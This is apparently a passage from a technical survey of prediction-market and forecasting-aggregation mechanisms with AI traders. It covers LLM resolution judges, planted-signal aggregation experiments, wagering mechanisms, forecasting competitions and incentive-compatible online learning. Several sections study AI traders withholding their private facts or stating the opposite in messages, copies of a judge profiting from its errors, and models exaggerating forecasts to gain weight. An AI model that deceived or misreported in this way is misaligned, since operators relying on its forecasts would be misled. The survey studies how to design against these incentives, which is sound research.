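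These results show that criticism can help a model revise its answer, but they provide little evidence about Hubinger's incentives. The first model stated its own opinion instead of predicting a person's, and neither model received a reward for its role. The baseline is the first answer, so some of the gain may come from having more time to reason. The stopping rule is also loose, since it counts the sequence 0.45, 0.55, 0.62 as settled even though the answer changed from no to yes. The same model always played both roles, so the critic probably shared many of the first model's blind spots. Gho and colleagues did not test deliberately deceptive traders.

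### Rewarding information after hearing the replies

An argument can look valuable until someone supplies the missing context. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which an event starts with a 10% probability. A true but misleading claim raises it to 40%, while the claim together with its context raises it only to 20%. Under a log score applied immediately, the claim alone seems to improve the forecast by 0.31 and the claim with its context by 0.04, so a seller paid by that score would leave out the context.

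Their remedy is to wait until every AI system has had a chance to contribute. The evaluator then uses everything it has learned to estimate how much each contribution improved its decision, and subtracts the contribution's price. In the example, the evaluator's final belief is 20%, so the misleading claim now scores −0.05 and the context that corrected it scores +0.09. For probability forecasts with log scores, this payment is the same as in the self-resolving market, with the evaluator's final belief as r. The method also covers choices with any number of options, so it generalizes Hubinger's proposal beyond yes-or-no forecasts.

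Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that in equilibrium the first system gives the most valuable information that no later reply can profitably undermine, and the others add nothing. The number of possible replies has to stay open, because a fixed group could collude. But the equilibrium can leave out the best information. Suppose a misleading rebuttal to a correct claim costs little to make but 100 units to answer. If the claim is worth less than that, nobody will make it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove, but have not yet proved, that the loss never exceeds the cost of defending the right answer.

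For markets that sell existing information, the paper proposes letting an AI buyer inspect an offer before paying and consult other sellers about whether it is worth buying. The buyer remembers what it learns at each level when it makes the final decision. For example, a buyer told that raw legumes are toxic might choose rice unless it also remembers that boiling removes the toxins. The paper provides working software for this, but its main results are theoretical.

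*Evidence Markets* (2026) goes further and settles the question using the evidence traders submit. For example, in a market on which of two language models is better, traders could submit the test questions that decide the winner. A trader's forecast then depends on what it plans to submit, so many beliefs are consistent with the same knowledge.

### AI models as judges

Sometimes the answer exists, but someone has to read the news and decide whether the event met the market's terms. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) tested three language models as judges of 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already settled. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and a small GPT model, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Each received the same search results, up to ten sources per question.

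| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after the models read one another's reasoning | 76.11% |

Voting helped little because the models' errors were correlated, at 0.53 to 0.69. Kota blames the poor result of deliberation on confident models persuading others to change correct answers, but the paper's counts don't support this. Only 88 answers changed during deliberation, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. The models in that test were already less accurate in the first round, before they saw one another's answers, so most of the gap must have another cause.

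The judges were right 88% of the time when all three agreed and 58% when they split. When they agreed and their average confidence was above the median, they were right on 97.87% of 563 questions. An operator could settle such questions automatically and send the other 626 to people. It should first test the confidence threshold on new questions, because Kota set it using these same questions. Accuracy also varied by subject, from 93% for sports to 58% for questions about companies.

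Judging errors affect the price even before the market settles. If the judge is wrong with probability e whatever the answer, a trader with belief q moves the price to

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e.

A trader that is 95% sure of Yes would leave the price at 0.80 if the judge is 83% accurate, and at 0.93 if the judge is 97.87% accurate. An operator that knows e can reverse the formula to recover the trader's belief, as long as traders can't tell which questions the judge will get wrong.

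A trader that is a copy of the judge can often predict the judge's mistakes, and it earns money when both misread the evidence in the same way. Suppose the true answer is Yes, but the judge will settle the market as No. With b = 100, a copy that lowers the price from 0.50 to 0.05 earns $64, while a model that reads the evidence correctly and raises the price from 0.50 to 0.95 loses $230. Over many questions, the market would reward resemblance to the judge and take money from the models that could have corrected it. If only copies of the judge could trade, its mistakes would be hard to notice, because the price and the verdict would usually agree.

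The judge should therefore come from a different developer than the traders, and the operator should check that the judge's errors are not closely correlated with theirs. The judge should work from evidence published after the event and never see the market price or the traders' arguments. Kota describes a deployed system, built for the settlement service UMA, that checks its AI verdicts against live prices on Polymarket. This comparison may catch careless errors, but it also gives traders some influence over the verdict. A safer check is for people to review a random sample of settled questions, including some on which all the judges agreed.

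## Testing whether models aggregate private information

Even with a reliable judge, an operator can't tell from the outcome of a real question why the price was wrong. Perhaps no model had the evidence, or the models had it and the market failed to combine it. Accurate prices are also hard to interpret. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four AI agents' probabilities had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the betting market's. The agents picked different winners in only eight matches, all close to even, so nothing suggested that any of them had private information.

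A planted-signal test checks whether a market combines its traders' private information. The operator invents a question, gives each model a private part of the answer, and checks whether the final price reaches the forecast that all the parts together imply. If it doesn't, missing information can't be the reason, because the operator knows what the traders know as a group. The traders can even be copies of one model, since Luo and colleagues point out that copies given different contexts differ only in their information.

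Economists have long run such tests with people, and human markets often fail them too. In a 2021 analysis of 664 laboratory markets, Page and Siemroth found that prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of the private information.

### Four versions of one question

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, by Spyros Galanis, reports on 4,076 planted-signal markets. In each market, three AI traders bet on whether a company's profits will exceed 1 million. They take turns in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds, using an LMSR with b = 100. The answer depends on three facts: whether sales exceed 1 million in country A, in country B and in country C. Each fact has an independent 50% chance of being true. All the traders know the rule linking these facts to the answer and which facts each trader can see.

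The table shows the four versions. The second-to-last column gives the probability that the last trader would assign to the correct answer using only its own facts. The last column gives the probability that the median market of January 2026 assigned to it.

| Version | The answer is Yes if | Each trader sees | True facts | Last trader alone | Median market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two facts are true | one fact | A, B, C | 0.75 | near 1 |
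| Medium | all three are true | one fact | A, B | 1.00 | near 1 |
| Hard | all three are true | one fact | A, B, C | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Very Hard | exactly two are true | two facts | A, B, C | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The Medium version is a weak test of aggregation because Trader 3 always trades last and can work out the answer without the other traders' information. Its own information is that fact C is false, which is enough to establish that the answer is No. A correct final price therefore shows only that the model can act on conclusive evidence.

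The securities are separable in all four versions, so Ostrovsky's theorem predicts that the price will approach the correct answer in every equilibrium, provided the traders can work out everything that the prices imply.

### How the price should move

In the Hard version, the chance that all three facts are true is 1/8 before anyone trades. Suppose the traders are myopic and all of them know it.

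1. Trader 1 sees that A is true. Its estimate is 1/4, so it moves the price to 0.25. If A were false, it would have pushed the price to almost zero, so the others can infer that A is true.
2. Trader 2 sees that B is true and moves the price to 0.50.
3. Trader 3 infers that A and B are both true, sees that C is true, and moves the price to almost 1.

The markets opened at 0.30, 0.50 or 0.70 instead of 1/8, which makes the first trade easy to misread. Trader 1 has good news but should lower the price. From 0.50, it expects to earn £13.1 by doing so, although it loses £69.3 once the answer turns out to be Yes. A model that treats every fall in the price as bad news will draw the wrong conclusion. To interpret the trade correctly, it has to work out what price trader 1 would have left if A were false.

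The Very Hard version needs a further level of reasoning. Each trader sees two true facts and can't tell whether the third is true, so each trader alone would forecast 50%.

1. Trader 1 sees B and C, and sets the price at 0.50. It would have chosen zero if both were false, so the others learn that at least one of them is true.
2. Trader 2 sees A and C. It still can't tell whether B is true, so it leaves the price at 0.50.
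3. Trader 3 sees A and B, and needs to know C. If C were false, trader 2 would have inferred from the first price that B was true. Exactly two facts would then be true, and trader 2 would have raised the price to almost 1. It didn't, so C must be true, the answer is No, and trader 3 should push the price to almost zero.

Trader 3 therefore has to work out what trader 2 inferred from trader 1's trade, using a price that didn't move as evidence. This is a version of the "dirty faces" or "muddy children" puzzle, in which each child sees every face but their own and figures out from the others' uncertainty whether their own is dirty.

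### Results for the January models

The first 1,772 markets used eight models: two versions each of Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash and small or older GPT models, plus the small open-weight models Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B. Galanis formed eight teams of three copies of the same model and four mixed teams. Across all versions, the median market gave the correct answer a probability of 0.91.

In the Very Hard version, the median was 0.50, the same forecast any trader would have made alone. The Hard version's 0.73 is well above the 0.25 that the last trader could justify alone, but it may overstate how much information the market combined. Each version always used the same facts, so the answer was always Yes in the Hard version and always No in the Very Hard one. The least capable teams' prices drifted to about 0.75 in both, so a tendency to buy Yes can look like aggregation in the Hard version. The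 most capable teams' prices stayed near 0.50 in both.

The medians also don't reflect the many large errors. In the Hard and Very Hard versions, the final prices had a worse average Brier score than a constant forecast of 50%. This was true at every market length, both for the January models and for the stronger models tested in April.

A market can reach a correct price without aggregating its traders' information. In the Easy market described earlier, trader 1 estimated 75% but bought enough shares to push the price to 0.995. Trader 2 then paid £499.52 for 500 shares that could pay at most £500. On its next turn, trader 1 still estimated 75% but kept its shares, though the price was about 1.00. The price was correct, but the same opening purchase would have left it almost completely wrong if B and C had been false.

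### What more capable models changed

In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the next table, a final price is correct if it is within 0.1 of the true value, near 0.50 if it is within 0.1 of 0.50, and confidently wrong if it is more than 0.9 from the true value. The remaining markets ended between these ranges.

| Version | Models | Correct | Near 0.50 | Confidently wrong |
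|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | January | 68.5% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| Easy | April | 80.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Medium | January | 69.3% | 4.6% | 15.2% |
| Medium | April | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hard | January | 44.0% | 8.3% | 26.4% |
| Hard | April | 51.4% | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Very Hard | January | 18.7% | 37.6% | 30.3% |
| Very Hard | April | 16.7% | 66.0% | 10.4% |

The April models did clearly better in the Easy and Medium versions. The improvement in the Hard version is small enough to be chance, given only 144 April markets per version. In the Very Hard version, the April models were confidently wrong much less often, but they weren't correct more often. The four most capable January teams already showed this pattern, with 22.2% correct, 56.2% near 0.50 and 9.0% confidently wrong.

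The Very Hard market would produce a price near 0.50 if every model worked out the right probability from its own two facts and learned nothing from the others' trades. That price is safer than a confident error for an operator who will act on it. But the operator still doesn't get the answer, even though the traders' combined information was enough to determine it.

Among the January teams, greater capability mostly prevented very large errors. A team that scored 10 points higher on a general index of model ability, where the teams ranged from 7 to 46, had an average log error about 2.2 lower, but the median error barely changed. Traders earned more when they were more capable than their rivals, and their earnings also varied with their position in the trading order. Trader 3 made about £20 on average, while traders 1 and 2 lost about £58 and £100.

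### What had no detectable effect

Accuracy did not measurably improve when traders were prompted to maximize profit over all rounds instead of the current one, when they could post public messages, or when markets lasted nine rounds instead of three. Galanis calculates that the smallest detectable effects on average log error, which had a standard deviation of 11.8, were about 0.8 for messages, 1.1 for planning prompts and 2.0 for market length. In the Hard version, a planning prompt could have fully corrected the typical market's error without being detected, so that result is uninformative.

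The result for messages is striking, because the traders could have settled any of these questions by each stating what they knew.

Feedback did not help either. In another 1,728 markets, the traders' prompts included a summary of results from the first wave, for instance that the third position was the most profitable and that messages had no effect on accuracy. The summary did not explain how to infer a fact from a price, so more specific feedback or training might still help.

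### Withheld information and badly timed honesty

The January traders wrote private notes to themselves, averaging 83.5 words, and public messages, averaging 40. Galanis treats the gap as a sign that they withheld information, but it is weak evidence that they planned to, since people also explain themselves at greater length in private notes. Prompting them to plan ahead widened the gap by less than one word.

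As a more direct measure, Gemini 3 Flash classified each message by whether it revealed the trader's fact, withheld it or stated the opposite. Traders were less open in the harder versions. The feedback also raised the odds of a message falling into a less honest category by a factor of about 2.4.

The timing of disclosure did not match any sensible plan. Once a trader has made its last trade, revealing what it knows can't reduce its profit. In a nine-round market, traders 1, 2 and 3 make their last trades in rounds 7, 8 and 9. The traders were more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, but not in rounds 7 and 8. The lack of extra openness in rounds 7 and 8 is only weak evidence of poor planning, because a trader that has finished doesn't gain from disclosure either. Openness in round 6 is harder to explain, since trader 3 will trade again in round 9 and may lose profit to a better-informed rival.

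Trader 3 always trades in rounds 3, 6 and 9, so the models may have been reacting to the round number or to their position. Either way, they did not adjust their disclosures to the number of trades they had left. The operator shouldn't assume that later models will plan as poorly, and misleading messages can do damage even when they are unplanned.

### Newer tests of reasoning about others

The September version of Galanis's paper doesn't test the stronger models released since April 2026. Other recent studies examine parts of the same skill, mostly with models from about the same period as those in Galanis's paper.

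*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) measures how many steps ahead a model can reason. In one of its games, two players each ask for a number from 50 to 70 and receive that amount. A player gets 24 more if it asks for exactly 2 less than its opponent. A player that ignores its opponent asks for 70, one that expects this asks for 68, one that expects 68 asks for 66, and so on. Zhang and Sarkar tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on up to ten steps in four games.

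When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, every model came within one step of the right depth in at least 80% of trials in each game. The models did less consistently well when they had to infer this from 30 of the opponent's past moves, as a trader has to infer information from past trades. With the least noisy moves, exact accuracy was 80% to 91% in the number game, 55% to 66% in a five-player version, 10% to 18% in an auction and under 3% in a bargaining game. So a model that can carry out many steps of reasoning may still misjudge how many steps the evidence calls for.

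Familiar wording may also make models look better than they are. *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) tested nine models on the muddy children puzzle and variants with new stories. Most models solved the standard form even in an unfamiliar story, but accuracy fell sharply when each of the ten characters could see only a random subset of the others. The models in the market experiment could describe the puzzle in a separate session, but Galanis found no sign in their messages that they recognized it in the Very Hard market.

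A better procedure might help. In *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), models reconstructed what each character in a story had seen, one character at a time. With this method, GPT-5.4, one of the April traders, answered every question correctly on a benchmark of nested beliefs. However, *EnactToM* (2026) distinguishes between reporting what others believe when asked and choosing actions that take those beliefs into account. A trader needs the second ability because it has to consider other traders' beliefs without being asked about them.

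Models may also give prices too little weight. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Expectation Signals*, found that AI agents playing households and company executives relied much more on individual signals than on aggregate ones. A market price is an aggregate signal, so a trading agent with the same tendency would rely more on its own information than on the price.

Failures to pool information also occur outside markets. Psychologists study them with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favor a wrong option and only the combined private clues reveal the right one. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) tested 15 models on such tasks. Discussion improved their accuracy, but teams did not reliably bring out the private clues, even when the individual models reasoned well.

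Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer an explanation. In their model, a correct minority can win over a team only if agents hide their disagreement with the majority less often than

γ/(γ + a).

Here a is how often an agent that publicly agrees with the majority also privately adopts the majority's answer, and γ is the net rate at which visible disagreement leads to corrections. With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the limit is 55%. In experiments with nine models, telling the models to answer honestly reduced the hiding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. Models that reasoned at length tended to share clues that supported their own answer and keep contrary ones private. An operator that allows messages should therefore ask traders for the evidence itself, including evidence against their own forecasts.

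### What limited reasoning means for the theorems

Separability guarantees that a profitable correction exists, but a model may not find it. In the Very Hard market, trader 3 can earn £69 by moving the price from 0.50 to almost zero, but only if it infers why trader 2 left the price unchanged. More rounds don't help a model that fails to make this inference. The experiment doesn't refute Ostrovsky's theorem, because the traders don't meet the theorem's assumptions.

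People don't meet these requirements either. In a 2015 study by Kneeland that Galanis cites, 93% of subjects chose rationally in the simplest sense, but only 22% behaved as if they could reason through four levels. An operator therefore needs securities that are separable and also require few inferences.

One solution, as in the Iowa example, is to sell bets on the underlying facts. In the Very Hard market, the operator could open separate yes-or-no markets on A, B and C. Trader 1 would push the prices of B and C to almost 1, and trader 2 would do the same for A. A trader that doesn't know a fact only has to leave its price alone. The operator could then apply the "exactly two" rule itself. With b = 100, the operator could lose up to £208 across the three markets, compared with £69 for a single market that opens at 0.50. This approach works only when the operator can list the relevant facts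 and knows how they combine.

### A checklist for testing a market

1. Invent the question and the facts, so that no model can look them up or remember them. Write versions in which the last trader needs zero, one and two inferences about the other traders.
2. Draw the facts and the trading order at random for every market. Otherwise, a habit of buying Yes or a strong model in the last position could look like aggregation.
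3. Give each model all the facts outside the market and ask for the answer. If it fails, the problem lies in its understanding of the question. Then give it only its own facts and check that it states the right probability.
4. Calculate the score the last trader would get from its own facts. Under the "all three" rule with random facts, this averages −0.28 on the log score, and the pooled facts score 0. A market that averages −0.28 has added nothing, even though it beats the starting forecast of 1/8, which averages −0.38. Report separately the markets in which the last trader couldn't have known the answer alone.
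5. Use the same b, balances and prompts as in the real market. Record each model's probability before and after it sees the price, and compare each trade with the myopic price path to find where the chain of inferences broke.
6. Include some noisy signals. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) told each of ten GPT-5.2 traders how many successes it had observed in a private set of random trials. If the pooled evidence of this kind implies 70%, a price of 99% is clearly an overshoot, whereas the all-or-nothing answers in the Galanis markets can reward overshooting.
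7. Run at least 100 markets per version, which gives a margin of about 10 percentage points on the share that end near the pooled forecast. Use the same facts when comparing two prompts. For conclusions that apply beyond one group of models, add more groups, because repeated runs of the same group tend to make the same mistakes.
8. Try a prompt that makes each model write down what price the previous trader would have left for each possible fact it might have seen. Keep the prompt only if it improves the scores on new draws.
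9. If the price still does no better than the last trader alone, sell bets on the individual facts or ask the models for their evidence directly. Repeat the test whenever a model changes.

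## Choosing between a market maker and other mechanisms

A market maker works best when models can learn from one another's trades, but the planted-signal tests show that they often can't. Other mechanisms don't require models to do this.

The right choice depends mainly on how the models report and what rewards they respond to. If they need to respond to one another over several rounds, a market maker gives the operator a running forecast. If each model reports only once, the operator can have the models stake money on their forecasts, with little or no subsidy. Some AI services may care less about a payout than about whether the operator uses their forecasts next time, in which case the rule for choosing among them becomes the incentive. If there are thousands of traders, they can trade directly with one another through an order book.

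### The average as a baseline

The simplest alternative is to ask every model once and average the answers. This needs no subsidy or set order of trading, and models that aren't paid for their forecasts have no payment to manipulate. An operator that runs all its own models should start with averaging, and switch to a market only if the market does better on resolved questions.

A weighted average can be hard to beat. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 language-model forecasters on ForecastBench in 16 groups, each with more than 1,000 shared questions. It fitted the weights on separate data. In 11 groups, some pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model, and in all 16 a pair came within 5% of its Brier score. Because each group had about 70 pairs, a few of these successes may be luck. Adding more models did not consistently help.

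*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament on the prospects of new ventures in which averaging and voting did worse than the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a combination of the top three models did worse. But to benefit from this result, an operator would have needed to know in advance which model would be best.

An average also can't combine independent evidence. Once a service gains money or influence from a larger weight, the operator needs a way to set weights that doesn't reward exaggeration.

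### Staking money on one forecast

In a wagering mechanism, each model submits a forecast and a stake before the outcome is known. Lambert and colleagues introduced the standard version, the weighted-score wagering mechanism, in 2008. If model i stakes wᵢ and its forecast scores sᵢ, its net payout is

wᵢ (sᵢ − Σ wⱼsⱼ / Σ wⱼ).

The sum in parentheses is the average score, weighted by the stakes. Multiplying out shows that the payouts add up to zero, so the operator pays nothing. If scores run from 0 to 1, no model can lose more than its stake.

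Suppose two models stake $10 each on a bet settled by the quadratic score plus 1, which runs from 0 to 1. One reports 80% and the other 50%. If the answer is Yes, they score 0.96 and 0.75, and the first wins $1.05 from the second. If the answer is No, the first loses $1.95 to the second. Each expects to gain 45 cents by its own forecast, so both are willing to bet. A model that suspected the other of having better evidence would refuse the bet.

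A model's payout includes its own score multiplied by wᵢ(1 − wᵢ/W), where wᵢ is its stake and W is the total staked. If this multiplier is the same for every outcome, a model scored with a proper scoring rule does best by reporting its true belief. But W depends on the other models' stakes, which may be correlated with the answer. Suppose a model stakes $1, believes Yes has a 50% chance, and expects its only rival to stake $3 if the answer is Yes and $1 if it is No. Its multiplier is then 0.75 for Yes and 0.50 for No, so it does best by reporting 60%.

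The stakes contain little information. A model that expects to beat the others should stake as much as it can, since its expected payout keeps rising with its stake, and one that expects to do worse should stake nothing. The operator therefore can't tell a small advantage from a large one by looking at the stakes.

The mechanism can also pay a model that has no information about the event. If two models report 80% and 20% and stake $10 each, a third can stake $10 on 50% and win 60 cents whatever the outcome, because a forecast midway between the other two scores higher than the average of their scores.

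### Making the stake measure the advantage

Luo and colleagues designed a mechanism called WALLA to fix the first two problems. Its net payout is

w(s − b − cw),

where s is the model's score, b is a baseline calculated only from the other models' forecasts and stakes, and c is a positive constant that makes large stakes expensive.

Honesty follows directly. The expected payout is

w E[s] − w E[b] − cw²,

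and the model's forecast affects only the first term. For any positive stake, the model therefore maximizes its expected score, and a strictly proper rule makes the honest forecast the unique best choice. This holds whatever the others do and however the model formed its belief, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

To find the best stake, let A = E[s − b] be the score advantage that the model expects over the baseline. Its expected payout is wA − cw², and the slope with respect to w is A − 2cw. The best stake is therefore

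w = A/(2c)

if A is positive, and zero otherwise. The expected payout at that stake is A²/(4c), so a model never expects to lose by taking part.

Suppose the baseline score is 0.75, which is what a 50% forecast earns under the score used above. If a model's probability for the event is 80%, its expected score is 0.84, which is 0.09 above the baseline. At 95%, its expected score is 0.9525, which is 0.2025 above the baseline, so it stakes 2.25 times as much. A model whose expected score is below the baseline stakes nothing. The operator then averages the forecasts, weighted by stake.

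The baseline has two versions. WALLA I uses the weighted average of the other models' scores, which still lets a model make a riskless profit without information when the others disagree. WALLA II uses the score of their average forecast instead, which removes this profit, but a model can sometimes earn more when a competitor's forecast improves.

WALLA's payouts no longer add up to zero, but the operator's loss has a limit that does not depend on the number of models or the amount staked. For scores between 0 and 1, the limit is 1/(4c). An operator willing to lose at most $20 per question would therefore offer an expected payout of $20 × A². A model that improves a 50% baseline to 80% would expect about 16 cents, compared with about $5.60 in an LMSR with the same worst-case loss. WALLA usually costs the operator much less than its limit, so the operator could raise the payouts. At the same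 limit, though, it gives models far less reason to pay for research than an LMSR does.

### How well WALLA worked

Luo and colleagues tested the mechanism with four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, including two specialized in medicine. They left the models unchanged and gave each a small network that learned to set its stake based on the model's internal activity. Each model's own payout and stake are enough to calculate what its best stake would have been, so the models don't have to share their data with each other.

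The comparison below includes weights from a central network that had access to the internal activity of all the models. The figures are accuracies for WALLA I.

| Test | Simple average | WALLA | Central weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one medical model, one given a relevant abstract | 71.7% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| Four different models, medical exam questions | 76.5% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| Four different models, general knowledge (MMLU) | 85.2% | 86.8% | 87.1% |
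| Four different models, one given a relevant abstract | 76.5% | 82.1% | 84.8% |
| The same, with an irrelevant abstract for another model | 74.6% | 81.2% | 84.4% |

WALLA's accuracy came within about three points of that of the central weights in every row, without access to the models' private data. When all the models were calibrated first, its accuracy in the last two rows rose to 86.2% and 87.2%, above that of the central weights.

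A synthetic forecasting test was harder for methods that rely on confidence, because the private evidence often made the correct forecast less certain. Weighting models by confidence therefore favored the uninformed ones. With four copies of a model, the forecasts differed from the correct probabilities by 33 percentage points for the simple average, 44 for confidence weighting, and 9 for WALLA. With twelve copies, WALLA's error grew to 24 points, while the error for the central weights rose only from 6 to 8. Many uninformed models that each stake a little can still outweigh the one with evidence.

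These tests measure how well models learn to stake, not whether they stay honest, because the models could not change their forecasts to earn more. On MMLU, all four models also lost money on average, although two of the losses were within the margin of error. In theory, a model's expected profit is positive only according to its own belief, and an overconfident model stakes too much. Independent services that kept losing money would probably leave the market.

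Extra accounts are a problem here too, because the proof of honesty covers only one account at a time. An owner with two could submit a bad forecast from one account to lower the other's baseline.

### Why the best score shouldn't win

Many forecasting competitions give a single prize to whoever has the best total score. This undermines the incentive to forecast honestly even if the score is proper, because a forecaster trying to finish first maximizes its chance of an exceptional score rather than its average score.

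Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, give an example with one event whose true probability is 50%. Three forecasters report 50%, 90% and 10%. The forecaster at 90% wins if the event happens, and the one at 10% wins if it doesn't. The forecaster with the correct probability never wins, but it would win half the time if it reported 0% or 100%. The problem also occurs in practice. The winner of a 2017 basketball competition on the data-science site Kaggle admitted to skewing their predictions.

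Witkowski and colleagues proposed a remedy called the Event Lotteries Forecaster Selection Mechanism, or ELF. For each event, a lottery gives one point to one of the n forecasters. Forecaster i's chance of getting it is

(1/n)(1 + sᵢ − average score of the others),

with scores between 0 and 1. The forecaster with the most points at the end wins the prize. In the example, the honest forecaster has a 38.7% chance of the point. If it reported 100%, its chance would be 47% if the event happened and 13.7% if it didn't, or 30.3% on average. Its chance is linear in its score, so the proper scoring rule's guarantee carries over. With independent events, a better chance at any point also means a better chance at the prize.

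The lottery makes it much harder to identify the best forecaster. Frongillo and colleagues prove that with n forecasters, the number of events the lottery needs grows in proportion to n log n, whereas the best-score rule would need a number proportional to log n if the forecasters were honest. For ten forecasters, the paper's formulas guarantee a 95% chance of picking one whose average squared error is within 0.1 of the best's after about 1,060 events with the best-score rule and 29,600 with the lottery. These are upper limits on the number of events needed, but few operators have thousands of comparable questions.

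A compromise is to select the winner with Follow the Regularized Leader, whose weights change only a little after each event. Frongillo and colleagues show that any report too far from a forecaster's belief is then worse for that forecaster than some other report, whatever the competitors do. Forecasts aren't exactly honest, but they are close enough that the number of events needed again grows only with log n.

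### Learning which model to trust

An operator that asks questions every week can update the weight it gives each model after each question. The models then compete for influence over the next forecast, and standard no-regret algorithms give them two reasons to misreport.

Weighted Majority multiplies a model's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is its loss and η is the learning rate. Because this function is curved, a model can raise its expected weight by gambling on a more extreme forecast than it believes. Suppose a model with a small weight believes 80%, all the others report 50%, and the loss is quadratic. The model maximizes its expected weight by reporting about 90% when η = 1 and 81% when η = 0.1. A lower learning rate reduces the exaggeration, but the operator takes longer to identify the better models.

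A related algorithm multiplies each weight by 1 − ηℓ, which is linear in the loss ℓ, and then divides by the total so the weights sum to 1. That division causes the second problem. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an expert that believes 50% when all the others report 0%. If the answer is Yes, the others lose weight and each unit of the expert's weight becomes a larger share of the total, so it gains by reporting more than 50%. With ten experts, equal starting weights and η = 0.5, its best report is about 62%.

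Their algorithm, Weighted-Score Update, avoids both problems by treating the weights as money in a wagering mechanism. Each model stakes a fraction η of its current weight, and its new weight is

wᵢ [1 − η(ℓᵢ − Σ wⱼℓⱼ)].

The new weights already add up to 1, and each is linear in the model's own loss. A model that maximizes only its weight on the next question therefore does best by forecasting honestly.

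As with the Kelly bettors, the regret bound follows because no weight can exceed 1. For K models with equal starting weights, regret over T questions is at most (ln K)/η + ηT. Setting η = √(ln K / T) makes this 2√(T ln K), which matches Weighted Majority's guarantee. For ten models and 300 questions, the bound is 53, or 0.18 per question. This is weak, because always forecasting 50% gives a quadratic loss of only 0.25 per question.

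Results on real forecasts were better than the bound suggests. Freeman and colleagues tested the algorithms on predictions for 267 American football games, made by people who had forecast every game of a season. Weighted-Score Update performed almost identically to the algorithm that multiplies weights by 1 − ηℓ. Weighted Majority did better than both, but all the algorithms received the same reports, so the results don't reflect any harm from strategic forecasts.

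An operator can save money by asking only one model per question, but regret then grows faster because the operator learns less about the other models. For this case, *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (Zimmert and Marinov, 2024) gives algorithms that keep reports honest and whose updates are linear in the loss. With K models and T questions, their regret grows roughly as √(KT), compared with T^(2/3) for the earlier honest method. For an operator that wants a team of m models instead, *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) shows how to select the team while keeping reports honest or nearly so.

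### Models that plan for later questions

Under Weighted-Score Update, a model that plans for its influence several questions ahead can sometimes gain by misreporting, though the gain was negligible in the examples that Freeman and colleagues found. They also proposed rerunning the ELF lottery after every question, which removes the incentive to misreport, but they couldn't prove that this version's regret per question shrinks to zero.

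*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) presents the first method with both properties. Before each new question, the operator picks one model at random for each past question and gives it a penalty point with probability ½ + ℓ/4, where ℓ is that model's loss on that past question. The operator then uses the forecast of the model with the fewest points. The proof of honesty requires the operator to discard these points and draw new ones before the next question.

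For N models and T questions, the method's regret grows as √(TN), up to a factor of log T that the researchers believe a better proof could remove. Without the honesty requirement, the best possible rate is √(T log N). The method has higher regret because it uses only one model's loss per question.

That drawback is serious for a typical operator. Suppose ten models have answered 300 questions. One model has an average loss of 0.16, and another always forecasts 50% and has a loss of 0.25. The lottery gives them about 16.2 and 16.9 penalty points on average, with random variation of about 4 points, so it hardly favors the better model. Weighted-Score Update would give the better model about ten times the other's weight.

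The honesty proof also assumes that each model treats the questions as independent. Questions about one drug's trial, approval and sales would violate this assumption. For most operators, Weighted-Score Update is the better choice even if some models plan ahead, because the known gains from misreporting are small.

### Why large markets use order books

In a limit order book, traders post offers to buy or sell at prices they choose, and the platform matches them. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, notes that the prediction markets with substantial trading volume, including Kalshi and Polymarket, work this way. Polymarket began with an automated market maker. According to *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Polymarket gave three reasons for switching to an order book: smaller gaps between buying and selling prices, support for orders at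 a chosen price, and growth without a subsidy for every market.

An order book also suits liquidity providers. An LMSR has to trade at its formula's price even when that price is out of date. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that liquidity providers in an order book can revise or cancel their offers when news arrives, and that they earn the bid-ask spread for taking the risk.

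*Who Aggregates Information?* (Zang, Andrade and Nakajima, 2026) studied 738,393 trades in Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin markets. Regular liquidity providers made 91.4% of their profit when the bets settled, by holding the side that other traders had underpriced. Retail traders lost money as a group. The paper argues that a provider can't profitably post prices within the range that news might reach, because better-informed traders would take those offers first. In its model of an order book and an LMSR market maker for the same event, informed traders therefore go to the LMSR, and the order book depends on traders who overpay. The paper doesn't test this prediction, because its data include no automated market maker.

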